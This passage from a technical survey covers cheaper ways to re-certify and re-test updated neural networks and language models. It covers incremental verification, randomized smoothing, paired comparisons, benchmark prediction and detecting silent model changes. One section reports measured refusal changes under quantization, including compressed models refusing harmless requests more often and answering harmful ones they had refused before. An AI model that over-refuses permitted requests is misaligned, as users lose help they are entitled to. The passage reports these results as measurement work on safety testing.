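Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks with 300 to 9,508 units. Five were image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For these, the property to prove was that no small change to an image's pixels alters its label. The others were the ACAS-XU networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The updates converted the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. IVAN was a geometric mean of 2.4 times faster than verifying the updated networks from scratch on the image classifiers, and 3.8 times faster on ACAS-XU.

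The largest speed-up was 43 times, on a problem where pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. In the same test, 83 easier problems sped up by less than 20% each or became slightly slower, but IVAN took only 16 seconds to solve all of them. IVAN therefore saves the most time on problems that take longest to verify.

Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives IVAN's speed-up over starting from scratch, and a figure below 1 means IVAN was slower.

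| Image classifier | Units | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, basic | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

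In every row, the gentler compression gives the larger speed-up, so smaller changes are faster to recheck. With random changes of 10%, however, verifying four of the five networks took longer with the old proof than without it, because IVAN made splits that no longer suited the weights.

The time needed to re-certify a network doesn't shrink to zero as the update gets smaller. As with test items, even a tiny change to an early weight alters the numbers at every leaf, so IVAN has to bound all of them again, and a relatively bounded method could do no better. IVAN speeds up re-certification by a constant factor. At 2.4 times faster, certifying a network and then ten updates takes about as long as 5.2 certifications from scratch, instead of 11.

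#### When the old tree is guaranteed to fit

For changes to the last layer only, Ugare and colleagues proved a limit within which the old tree must still work. Suppose the property is that a single output stays above some value. Let m be the smallest margin by which the old proof cleared that value, and let η be the greatest possible length of the list of activations entering the last layer, treated as a vector. The old tree still proves the property if

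*norm of the weight change ≤ m / η.*

Changing the last layer's weights can't move the output by more than the norm of the change times the length of the activations. If m is 0.5 and η is 10, the norm of the change can therefore be at most 0.05, or about 0.003 per weight when spread evenly over 256 weights. Beyond that limit the old tree may still work, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Within the limit, the developer only needs to calculate the norm, not run the verifier. The norm alone is a poor guide, but the old proof also provides the margin and the size of the activations. Ugare and colleagues left the equivalent limit for changes throughout the network to future work.

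#### Finding a failure is faster than ruling one out

In 2025, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues improved on IVAN with a tool called Olive, described in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*. Olive uses the same kind of tree as IVAN but first checks the leaves that look most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by their depth and old bounds. The researchers tested it on 1,445 problems from 15 compressed or pruned networks (pruning sets some weights to zero). IVAN was on average 1.59 to 3.59 times faster than ordinary branch and bound, depending on the network, which is close to IVAN's original results. Olive was faster than IVAN on 14 of the 15 networks.

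Almost all of Olive's advantage over IVAN came from problems where the updated network broke the property. The search can stop at the first counterexample, so checking the right leaf early saves a lot of time. When the property held, Olive took about as long as IVAN because both had to prove every leaf. Olive therefore helps developers reject bad updates quickly but does little to speed up the approval of good ones.

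In the same tests, the incremental tools usually beat α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that starts from scratch each time. The comparison may be unfair to α,β-CROWN, which gets much of its speed from GPUs, because the description of the test machine lists only its 60 virtual CPUs and its memory. A better-engineered verifier that starts from scratch can easily cancel out a constant-factor speedup from reuse. Developers would ideally combine incremental verification with techniques designed for starting from scratch, but *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) treats that combination as an open question.

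### Interval networks: certifying a range of weights in advance

Wei and Liu reduce the work needed after an update by doing more beforehand. They replace each weight with an interval and calculate the range of outputs that weights inside those intervals could produce. If the whole range is acceptable, one certificate covers every network whose weights stay inside the intervals.

In the two-unit example, suppose we replace the weight −2 with the interval from −2.1 to −1.9. When the first unit is off, the output is at most 10.5, which is still below 12. The developer can later change the weight to −2.1 without a new proof. The interval could extend to −2.4, where the bound reaches exactly 12. At −2.5 the property is false, because an input of −5 gives 12.5.

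The developer stores the weight intervals, the input regions from the old proof, and the range of outputs for each region. Every layer may change, as long as each weight stays in its interval. To check an update, the developer compares each changed weight with the two ends of its interval. This check is bounded in the strict sense, since the work depends only on how many weights changed and not on how hard the original proof was. If a weight leaves its interval, the verifier has to build a new interval network.

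Wei and Liu tested this on a network that predicts a person's movements and keeps learning while in use. It has four layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer. Verifying the network from scratch after each training step took 11.55 seconds on average. Reusing the old division of the input region cut this to 3.90 seconds, and adding intervals cut it to 0.43 seconds. The share of the input region that the verifier could prove safe fell from 93.70% to 93.14%. When training changed only the last layer, they also stored the ranges of values entering that layer, and the time fell from 11.40 to 0.12 seconds.

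These savings are much larger than IVAN's because the updates were single training steps with a small learning rate, so the intervals could be very narrow. Wider intervals allow larger updates, but they also widen the output range, which eventually becomes too wide to prove the property. The output range widens more in deeper networks. If a network only multiplies and adds positive numbers and every weight may grow by 5%, the largest possible output grows by 22% over four layers and nearly fiftyfold over 80. Fine-tuning for thousands of steps may move the weights outside any interval narrow enough to be useful.

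### Learned conflicts: the weights must stay the same

Elsaleh and colleagues store a different part of the old proof. When the verifier shows that no input can break the property while certain units are on and certain others are off, it records that combination as a conflict. In later searches, a separate logic solver detects the combination and the verifier skips it.

This is sound only if the network stays the same and the new question is at least as narrow as the old one, with a smaller input region, a smaller set of forbidden outputs, or both. An input that broke the property in the smaller region would also break it in the larger one, where the verifier has already ruled that combination out.

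Reusing a stored conflict after the weights change can make a verifier miss a real failure. In the two-unit example, the old proof shows that the output can't exceed 12 while the first unit is off. After the weight −2 becomes −2.5, the input −5 turns the first unit off and gives 12.5. A verifier that reused the old conflict would skip this case and issue a false certificate. IVAN avoids the problem because it keeps only the list of cases and proves each one again.

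Conflicts can still help when a change in deployment context narrows the input region, for example when a developer adds a filter that rejects extreme sensor readings. If the old proof attempt succeeded, its result already covers the narrower region. If it found a counterexample or ran out of time, the developer has to try again on the narrower region, and reusing the conflicts saves time.

Reusing conflicts saved a modest amount of time. Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest pixel change that an MNIST classifier could tolerate, which means asking the same question about many regions of different sizes. Reuse cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up. The speed-up was 1.92-fold on 491 questions about a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking system, where the verifier repeatedly divided the input region.

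### Incremental randomized smoothing

Exact proofs become too expensive for large image classifiers. Randomized smoothing scales much further but gives a statistical guarantee. A smoothed classifier runs the network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. Let p be a lower bound on the probability of that label and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If p is above one half, the label stays the same for every change to the image whose norm is at most

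*σ · Φ⁻¹(p),*

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 1 and p = 0.90, this radius is 1.28.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) adapts this method to updated networks. If the old and new versions disagree on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies, the new version gives the old label with probability at least p − ζ, so its radius is at least σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ). If ζ is 0.01, the radius in the example falls from 1.28 to 1.23.

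The quantity ζ is a disagreement rate, measured on noisy copies of one image. The method needs fewer samples when ζ is small, because a rate near zero is easier to estimate than one near one half. Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate to within half a percentage point takes 41,500 samples if the true rate is 5% and 216,900 if it is 50%. With 8-bit weights, their average bound on ζ was below 1%.

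For each image, the evaluator stores the label, p, the random seeds that generated the noise and the old network's answers. This took less than 2 megabytes in the largest test. The evaluator can then use the seeds to recreate the same noisy copies and run only the new network on them. The theorem allows any change to the weights and limits only how often the two networks' answers differ. When p is very close to 1, subtracting ζ shrinks the radius considerably. For example, lowering p from 0.999 to 0.989 reduces the radius from 3.09 to 2.29. In those cases the method ignores the old estimate and samples the new network directly.

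On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the incremental method cut the time to certify a network with 8-bit weights from 2.91 hours to 0.71, making it 4.1 times faster for the same average radius. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it was only 1.24 to 1.33 times faster, but this still saved up to 13 hours. For an ImageNet network with 20% of its weights pruned, it could be slower than starting over, at 0.87 times the speed.

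Each certificate in these tests holds with at least 99.8% confidence, so about one in 500 could be wrong. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a developer certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the plain network to avoid running the network many times per image, the deployed system has no certificate.

### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams, with α,β-CROWN in first place. It still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

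The 2026 problems include the small ACAS-XU networks, image classifiers, vision transformers (image models that use attention) and a text set called safeNLP. One network, VGG-16, has about 138 million weights in its standard form. Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because a large network can be easy to verify if the input region is so small that few units switch between on and off. The most powerful machine available had a single graphics chip with 24 gigabytes of memory. A 70-billion-parameter language model at two bytes per weight needs 140 gigabytes just to store its weights.

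Certificates also depend on the deployment context. Many verifiers model exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds its numbers. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules for checking counterexamples, because an input very close to the boundary may break a property on one system and satisfy it on another. If the old proof has only a tiny margin, new serving software could therefore break the property even though the weights are the same.

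#### Why language models are different

A competition problem must state its property as constraints on the network's numerical inputs and outputs. This suits an aircraft network, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. One standard ACAS-XU property requires one of the outputs to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

Nobody has written "the model never helps a user build a weapon" in this form. The input region would have to contain every way of asking for such help, and meaning doesn't correspond to a simple range of numbers. A 20-word request with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions, not counting other languages, longer conversations and disguised requests. The output is just as hard to describe. Whether an answer is harmful depends on hundreds of tokens together, so a verifier would have to follow the network through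 hundreds of runs, one for each token.

Another network could act as the grader, with the property being that its harm score stays below a threshold. The competition's new format allows properties that involve several networks. But the certificate would cover only what the grader scores as harmful, and the verifier would still need a description of the inputs. A developer can state narrower properties, such as that small changes to the numbers representing one prompt don't alter the next token. A proof of that would be sound, and perhaps reusable after an update, but it would show very little about whether the updated model is safe to release. To judge safety, evaluators still rely on statistical estimates from test samples.

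## Can old test results be reused, so that fewer tests are rerun?

The simplest way to reuse test results is to rerun only the items that the old version failed. The evaluator assumes that the new version still passes everything the old one passed, and adds any newly solved items to the old score. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, measured the error this causes. Their system sends each programming problem to the language model that ranks best for that kind of problem, so they need a way to update the rankings without rerunning every test when a provider releases a new version. For five new releases, they compared the score estimated by rerunning only the old failures with the new version's score on all 820 problems. The last column gives the gap between the two scores as a number of problems.

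| Update | Old score | Estimate from old failures | Full evaluation | Output tokens saved | Missed regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.6-Luna | 78.66% | 96.46% | 93.78% | 77% | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B to Qwen3.5-27B | 86.46% | 93.90% | 89.39% | 82% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash | 86.10% | 97.68% | 95.85% | 86% | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.07% | 97.20% | 95.37% | 82% | 15 |
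| Grok 3 to Grok 4.1 | 88.41% | 97.68% | 95.98% | 89% | 14 |

The estimates were 1.70 to 4.51 points too high because the method can't detect regressions. The new Qwen model solved 61 of the 111 problems the old one had failed, but failed 37 of the 709 the old one had solved. Its score rose by 2.9 points, while the estimated rise was 7.4.

Chen and colleagues could tolerate this error because they only needed to know which model was best, and the estimates kept the five models in the right order, apart from one tie. They suggest a full evaluation once a year to catch regressions, but a developer deciding whether to release an update can't wait that long.

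The number of tests this method reruns also depends on how often the old version failed, not on the size of the update, so a one-word prompt edit takes as many reruns as a new model. If the old version passed every item of a safety test, the method reruns nothing and reports another perfect score, even if the update caused new failures.

Also rerunning a random sample of the old passes would remove the bias. For the Qwen update, rerunning 200 of the 709 old passes would have estimated the regressions with a standard error of about 1.2 points of the total score. With the 111 old failures, that makes 311 tests, or 38% of the full set.

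### Comparing two versions on the same items

An evaluator who has stored the old version's answers can run the new version on a random sample of the same items and study only the differences. This takes far fewer items than measuring each version separately.

Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and let D be the new grade minus the old grade on a randomly chosen item. D is 0 unless the item flips, in which case it is 1 or −1. D² is therefore 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, so its average is the flip rate. The variance of D, which determines the margin of error, is at most the average of D². The flip rate is in turn at most the disagreement rate d, as long as the grader gives identical answers the same grade. To estimate the change in score to within ±w with 95% confidence, the evaluator therefore needs at most about

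*n = 1.96² · d / w²*

items. If d is 4% and w is 1 percentage point, n is about 1,540. If the evaluator instead tested the two versions on separate random samples, the variances of both scores would add up. With both versions near 80% accuracy, each would need about 12,300 items.

The number of items needed falls in proportion to the disagreement rate d, so smaller changes take less work to measure. When d is 1%, about 380 items are enough. The size of the test suite doesn't appear in the formula, so a suite of 10,000 items needs no more runs than one of 2,000. The evaluator doesn't know d in advance, but can estimate it from the first few hundred items and then decide how many more to run.

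Noise limits how few tests can be rerun. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on the server, 2.5% of one model's final answers to school mathematics problems changed. With that much noise, even comparing two runs of an unchanged system takes about 960 test items for a margin of ±1 point.

Grading also takes much less work, because the evaluator can skip every item on which the old and new answers are identical. With 1,540 items and 4% disagreement, only about 60 need grading. If a doctor needs ten minutes to judge each new answer, that takes about 10 hours instead of 257.

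This saving mostly disappears when the answers are free text. Dutta and colleagues note that exact matches between models are rare on tasks where they write out their answers. In the test by Xin and colleagues, the load changed the text of 60% of the answers, even though few of the final results changed. A program can extract the final number from a mathematics answer and compare only that. But to judge whether a reply to someone in distress is appropriate, a grader has to read nearly every new reply. The comparison still gives a precise estimate, because the variance depends on flips and not on differences in wording.

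The new version's score can be uncertain even when the change from the old version is measured accurately, which matters when the verdict depends on a threshold. If the old version was run on only those 1,540 items, both scores have a margin of ±2 points. But if the old version was once run on 50,000 items, its score is accurate to within about 0.35 points. Adding the measured change then gives the new score to within about 1.1 points, after 1,540 new runs. Without the old results, the same accuracy would take about 5,000 runs.

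### Testing every new version with ease.ml/ci

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system on this principle. In software engineering, continuous integration means automatically testing a program after every change. In ease.ml/ci, the user writes a condition using the new accuracy, the old accuracy and the disagreement rate. For example, a new model might have to be at least 2 points more accurate than the old one and change fewer than 10% of the predictions. The user also sets a margin of error and a confidence level.

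The system turns each estimate into a range, so a test's result can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The user decides in advance whether to reject the model when the result is "unknown", which ensures that bad models rarely get through, or to accept it, which ensures that good ones are rarely blocked.

When a condition limits how often the new model's predictions may differ from the old one's, ease.ml/ci first runs both models on unlabelled examples, which have no correct answer attached, and counts the differences. This needs no human work. If the models differ too often, the new one fails. Otherwise, the low disagreement rate lets the system compare their accuracy with fewer labelled examples.

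Renggli and colleagues wanted 99.99% confidence and a margin of 1 point for a series of 32 models. Standard bounds that ignore the similarity between versions require about 267,000 labelled examples. If each new model changes at most 10% of the predictions, about 29,000 are enough. Both numbers are much larger than 1,540 because the confidence level is higher, the models may differ more, and the guarantee must cover all 32 comparisons.

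The labelling team can wait until a developer submits a new model and then label only the examples on which the new and old models disagree, rather than labelling the 29,000 examples at the start. A single comparison requires 2,188 labels, which take about three hours at five seconds each.

The researchers also tried the system on eight successive models from a 2019 competition to recognise emotions in text messages. Standard bounds would have required 44,268 test examples for a margin of 2 points, but the organisers had released only 5,509. Those were enough because consecutive models differed on no more than 10% of the examples. Under all three conditions, the system kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth, in line with the models' accuracy on the test data.

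These savings depend on labels being expensive and runs being cheap, as they were for the small classifiers of 2019. Agents often cost more to run than to grade. At the lowest price that Shi and colleagues reported for SWE-bench Verified, running one agent on 29,000 tasks would cost more than $40,000, while a program can check the results. A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, so ease.ml/ci prompts users for a new one after a fixed number of comparisons.

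### Rare failures

Paired comparison doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to rule out a rare failure. Suppose the old version failed none of 300,000 test conversations, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If the new version fails on some input, either the old version failed there too or the failure is a regression. Therefore

*new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + regression rate,*

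where the regression rate is the share of all inputs that go from pass to fail.

The evaluator could show that the new version fails fewer than 2 times in 100,000 by showing that the regression rate is below 1 in 100,000. That takes about 300,000 comparisons without a regression, and each one requires a run of the new version. Grading those 300,000 runs directly would support a tighter bound of 1 in 100,000, without using the old results.

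Incremental randomized smoothing used the same kind of sum and needed fewer samples because the disagreement rate was easier to estimate than the probability it replaced. But when failures are rare, the disagreement rate and the failure rate are both near zero and equally hard to estimate.

The old results can still reduce the amount of grading. If 4% of the 300,000 answers differ, the grader only has to look at those 12,000. The old results can also reduce the number of runs if the evaluator can identify the affected area without running the model. The online shop's calculator fix, for example, affected 3% of the tests. To keep the overall regression rate below 1 in 100,000, the rate among the affected conversations has to be below about 1 in 3,000. Testing that takes about 9,000 runs, or 3% of a full evaluation. This doesn't work for changes to the weights, because they can affect nearly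 every conversation.

### How often compression flips answers

Published flip rates for compressed models can be used to estimate how many items a paired comparison might need. The highest rate in the comparison by Dutta and colleagues was 13.6%. At that rate, measuring the change in score to within ±1 point takes about 5,200 items, more than three times as many as at a flip rate of 4%.

The flip rate depends on the test as well as the update. One 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of the answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. On GSM8K, which requires several steps of reasoning, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions had flip rates of 12% to 30%. An evaluator therefore can't use a flip rate from one benchmark to plan a test on another. These rates also leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise the MMLU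 figure by 43%.

Easy tests have fewer flips because they produce fewer wrong answers, which are the ones that change most easily. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's first choice led its second by an average of 0.758 in probability when the model was right, and 0.434 when it was wrong. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes a similar earlier finding by Proskurina and colleagues that compression reduced confidence most on questions where the uncompressed model was already unsure.

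Developers often report how much compression shifts a model's probabilities rather than how many answers it changes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* compares the two for 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. One measure of the shift is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, and the other gives 65% and 35%, the total variation is 0.05. The share of positions at which the most probable token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

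KL divergence, a more common measure, was harder to interpret because the same value could correspond to very different numbers of changed tokens on different models and texts. In comparisons between pairs of compressed models across different settings, the model with the smaller KL divergence had changed more tokens in 11% of cases. With total variation, this happened in 1% of cases. But both measures concern single tokens after identical text, so neither shows how many complete answers will go from right to wrong.

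#### Safety tests can hide flips too

Like an accuracy score, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses can stay almost the same while its responses to individual requests change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested models on 320 harmful requests after storing their activations for earlier tokens with fewer bits, which changes the deployment context but not the weights. With 4-bit storage, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model stopped refusing 23 requests (20.2% of those it had refused before) and started refusing 16 others.

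A model's refusal rate can rise even though it now answers some requests it used to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% of the requests originally and 76.6% with 3-bit storage, yet it answered about 25 requests that it had previously refused. A developer who looked only at the rate would have concluded that the model had become safer. Gemma-2-9B changed much less under 4-bit storage, with about one refusal in 233 becoming an answer.

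Changes in different models can cancel out in an average in the same way. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models refuse harmless requests. Across all the models, 4-bit compression raised the rate only from 18.6% to 19.1%. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and fell by 15.2 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. No model's rate changed significantly with 8-bit compression.

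The effect of compression also depends on the method. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an audit by Kadadekar in which some methods changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while one popular 4-bit format never changed them by more than 3. Another audit, by Kharinaev and colleagues, covered 66 compressed models and found no method that was consistently the safest. So a good result for one compressed model is weak evidence about another, even if both use 4 bits.

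*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) works out how much can be learned about individual items from the two overall scores. If the old and new versions both score 80%, anywhere from 0% to 20% of items could have regressed.

### Predicting a full score from a few items

A different approach reuses the results of many earlier models to estimate a new model's score on a whole benchmark from a small subset of its questions. If models that solve one question almost always solve another, an evaluator can ask the new model only the first and infer its result on the second.

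Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes an item is

*P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),*

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 2 and b is 1, a model with ability 1.5 has a 73% chance of passing, and one with ability 0.5 has a 27% chance.

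The evaluator first estimates the difficulty and discrimination of every item from stored results. Next, they group items that behave alike and choose a representative from each group. They run the new model on these representatives, estimate its ability, and predict its results on the other items. The estimated score combines the real results with the predictions. Maia Polo and colleagues used a version with several abilities per model, since a model can be good at history and bad at algebra.

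The best method in "tinyBenchmarks" used 100 questions to estimate models' scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000, with an average error of just under 2 points. A random sample of 100 questions would be less accurate, with a standard error of 4 points for a model that gets 80% right. But the method only predicts the model's results on the other 99% of questions. If an update damages the model's knowledge of one subject and none of the 100 questions depends on it, the estimate won't change.

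*Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simpler method for image classifiers, called Sort & Search. The method sorts a large set of images by how many earlier models classified each one correctly. It then runs a new model on images spaced evenly along the list and finds the point that best separates the model's passes from its failures. It predicts that the model will pass every easier image and fail every harder one. On a collection of 1.69 million images and about 31,000 models, plus a similar collection with fewer models, this cut the computation from 180 GPU days to 5 GPU hours.

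Sort & Search gives a prediction for each image, but it is poorly suited to finding regressions. With 100 images tested, 15% to 17% of the predictions were wrong, which is more than the flip rate of most updates. The method also can't represent a typical update. Moving the dividing point can turn some predicted fails into passes or some passes into fails, but not both at once, whereas compression usually causes gains and regressions together.

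Prabhu and colleagues point out that a correct total is weak evidence that the predictions for individual items are correct. If a model fails the first three of six items and passes the last three, a method that predicts the exact opposite gets every item wrong but the total right.

#### Choosing the items for each model

A fixed subset wastes runs on items that are far too easy or too hard for the model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, choose each item according to the answers so far, like some computerised school exams. The information an item provides about ability is

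*a² · P(pass) · (1 − P(pass)),*

which is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative remaining item.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted the items using results from 102 models and tested the method on 61 to 94 saved versions from each of six training runs. This is a useful test for incremental evaluation because each saved version is an update of the one before. On MMLU, the method's results varied less from one version to the next than results from random samples fifty times as large. They also predicted the models' ranks on a related benchmark better. The results are ability estimates, so an evaluator whose policy sets a pass mark in percent has to convert them.

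*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same way of choosing items to safety tests. The method can estimate general safety with fewer items, but it is poorly suited to finding rare failures. An item that the model passes 99.9% of the time provides about 1/250 as much information about the model's ability as an equally discriminating item it passes half the time. The method will therefore tend to skip that item, even though a single failure on it may matter.

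#### Models unlike those seen before

Predicting a new model's score from earlier models' results works well only if the new model behaves like the earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, using results from at least 84 models per benchmark. Each method had to estimate a new model's score on the full benchmark after running it on only 50 items. In one experiment, the new models were a random selection from the same group as the earlier ones. In another, they fitted each method to the weaker half of the models and tested it on the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

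| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger than old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Item response theory, as in tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression method was the most accurate for similar models and one of the worst for stronger ones, because it had learned patterns that no longer applied. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same problem on seven datasets, where every prediction method except AIPW was less accurate for stronger models than averaging a random sample. *Zipbench* (2026) describes a newer method with an average error of 3.1 points on models whose accuracy was outside the range used to build it, compared with 3.8 for tinyBenchmarks.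 That test compared it only with other prediction methods, not with a random sample.

Running more items is a simple alternative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a random sample beats every method if it has twice as many items. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points. For similar models, however, 100 random items gave an error of 3.3 points, while the best method reached 2.7 with only 50. A random sample also has the drawback that its accuracy varies from one draw to the next, as *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) notes.

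Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) predicts the new model's result on every item, then corrects the estimate using the prediction errors on the items actually run. If the predictions are useless, the estimate is about as accurate as one from a random sample. When the only prediction is the old version's stored grade, the formula reduces to the old version's full score plus the average change on the rerun items, which is the same as the paired comparison.

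After a small update, the old version's results are usually the best available predictor of the new version's. Zhang and colleagues found that most methods made smaller errors on models that resembled the earlier ones, and few models resemble each other as closely as two versions of the same system. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) describes a method that automatically selects earlier models whose results agree with the new one's on a first set of items. But an update with an unexpected side effect breaks the resemblance. After the SQL fine-tuning that Li and colleagues studied, the model followed all the instructions in 123 fewer of the 541 prompts. An evaluator who relied on uncorrected predictions from the old version would have missed the drop, while a paired comparison on a random sample of 100 prompts would almost certainly have revealed it.

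### When the grader changes

Stored grades also become unreliable if the grader changes, even when the tested system stays the same. A language model used as a grader can easily change, because its provider may replace it with a newer version.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* measured how switching to a newer model affects the grading of search results for relevance, on a scale from 0 to 3. The study changed only the model, not the grading instructions, and compared the grades with human ones. A regression here means that the older model's grade matched the human grade and the newer model's didn't.

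With a prompt that asks for the grade directly, the regression rate was 2.3% for the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash and 28.0% for the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. The paper describes the 28.0% as the share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades that GPT-5 Mini got wrong. But that share must be at least a third, because GPT-4o Mini matched the human grades at most 60% of the time and GPT-5 Mini matched them 20 to 22 percentage points less often. The 28.0% is therefore more likely a share of all grades.

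Newer graders weren't consistently worse. With a different prompt, which has the model score a passage against a list of questions, GPT-5 Mini agreed with humans more often than GPT-4o Mini did. But in 18.3% of the sampled Gemini Flash regressions under this prompt, the newer model reasoned correctly and then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. When the researchers repeated the Gemini tests three times, the rate of agreement with humans varied by less than 0.1 points, so noise doesn't explain the overall changes.

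If a developer compares stored grades from an old grader with new grades from a replacement that fails an additional 5% of answers, an unchanged system will seem 5 percentage points worse. A more lenient replacement could hide a real decline.

To separate the two effects, the developer needs the old answers as well as the old grades, so that the new grader can mark both versions' answers. For the example with 1,540 items and 4% disagreement, it has to mark about 120 answers instead of 60, but the old version doesn't have to run again. This gives only the change in score. To find the score itself, the developer must also have the new grader mark a sample of the unchanged answers, since it may fail some that the old grader passed. Someone also has to check the new grader against human judgements, because it can make the same mistake on both versions.

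## Can the behaviours that an update changed be found cheaply?

A paired comparison on a random sample measures how much an update changed behaviour, but not which behaviours changed. If the update flips the results of 20 items in a 500-item suite, a random sample of 50 will contain about two of them. To find the other 18 without running the whole suite, the evaluator needs some clue about which behaviours changed. Clues can come from the two versions' outputs on unrelated text, from the numbers inside the networks, or from the data used to make the update.

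### Detecting that a model has changed

Companies that use a model over the internet don't always hear when the provider changes it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the two tests.

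In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for such changes that needs only samples of text. Both versions continue the same 25 Wikipedia snippets, about ten times each, for up to 50 tokens. The test counts the positions at which two continuations have the same token. If nothing has changed, a continuation from the old version should match one from the new version about as often as two from the old version match each other. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model, but it was much less likely to detect 16-bit versions.

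The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training examples were computer code and the test text was Wikipedia. Audits costing less than $1 each showed that the outputs of 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models differed from those of the weights Meta had released. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test usually missed compression in smaller models, with a detection rate below 20% and often close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone.

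Token probabilities reveal much smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model only the letter "x", ask for one token and record the probabilities of the leading candidates. These vary a little with server load, so the method compares averages over several requests. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example. The researchers compared it with two other methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. In their table, AUC is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5.

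| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

LoRA fine-tuning at the small learning rate tested was hard to detect with any of the methods. In one small Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning.

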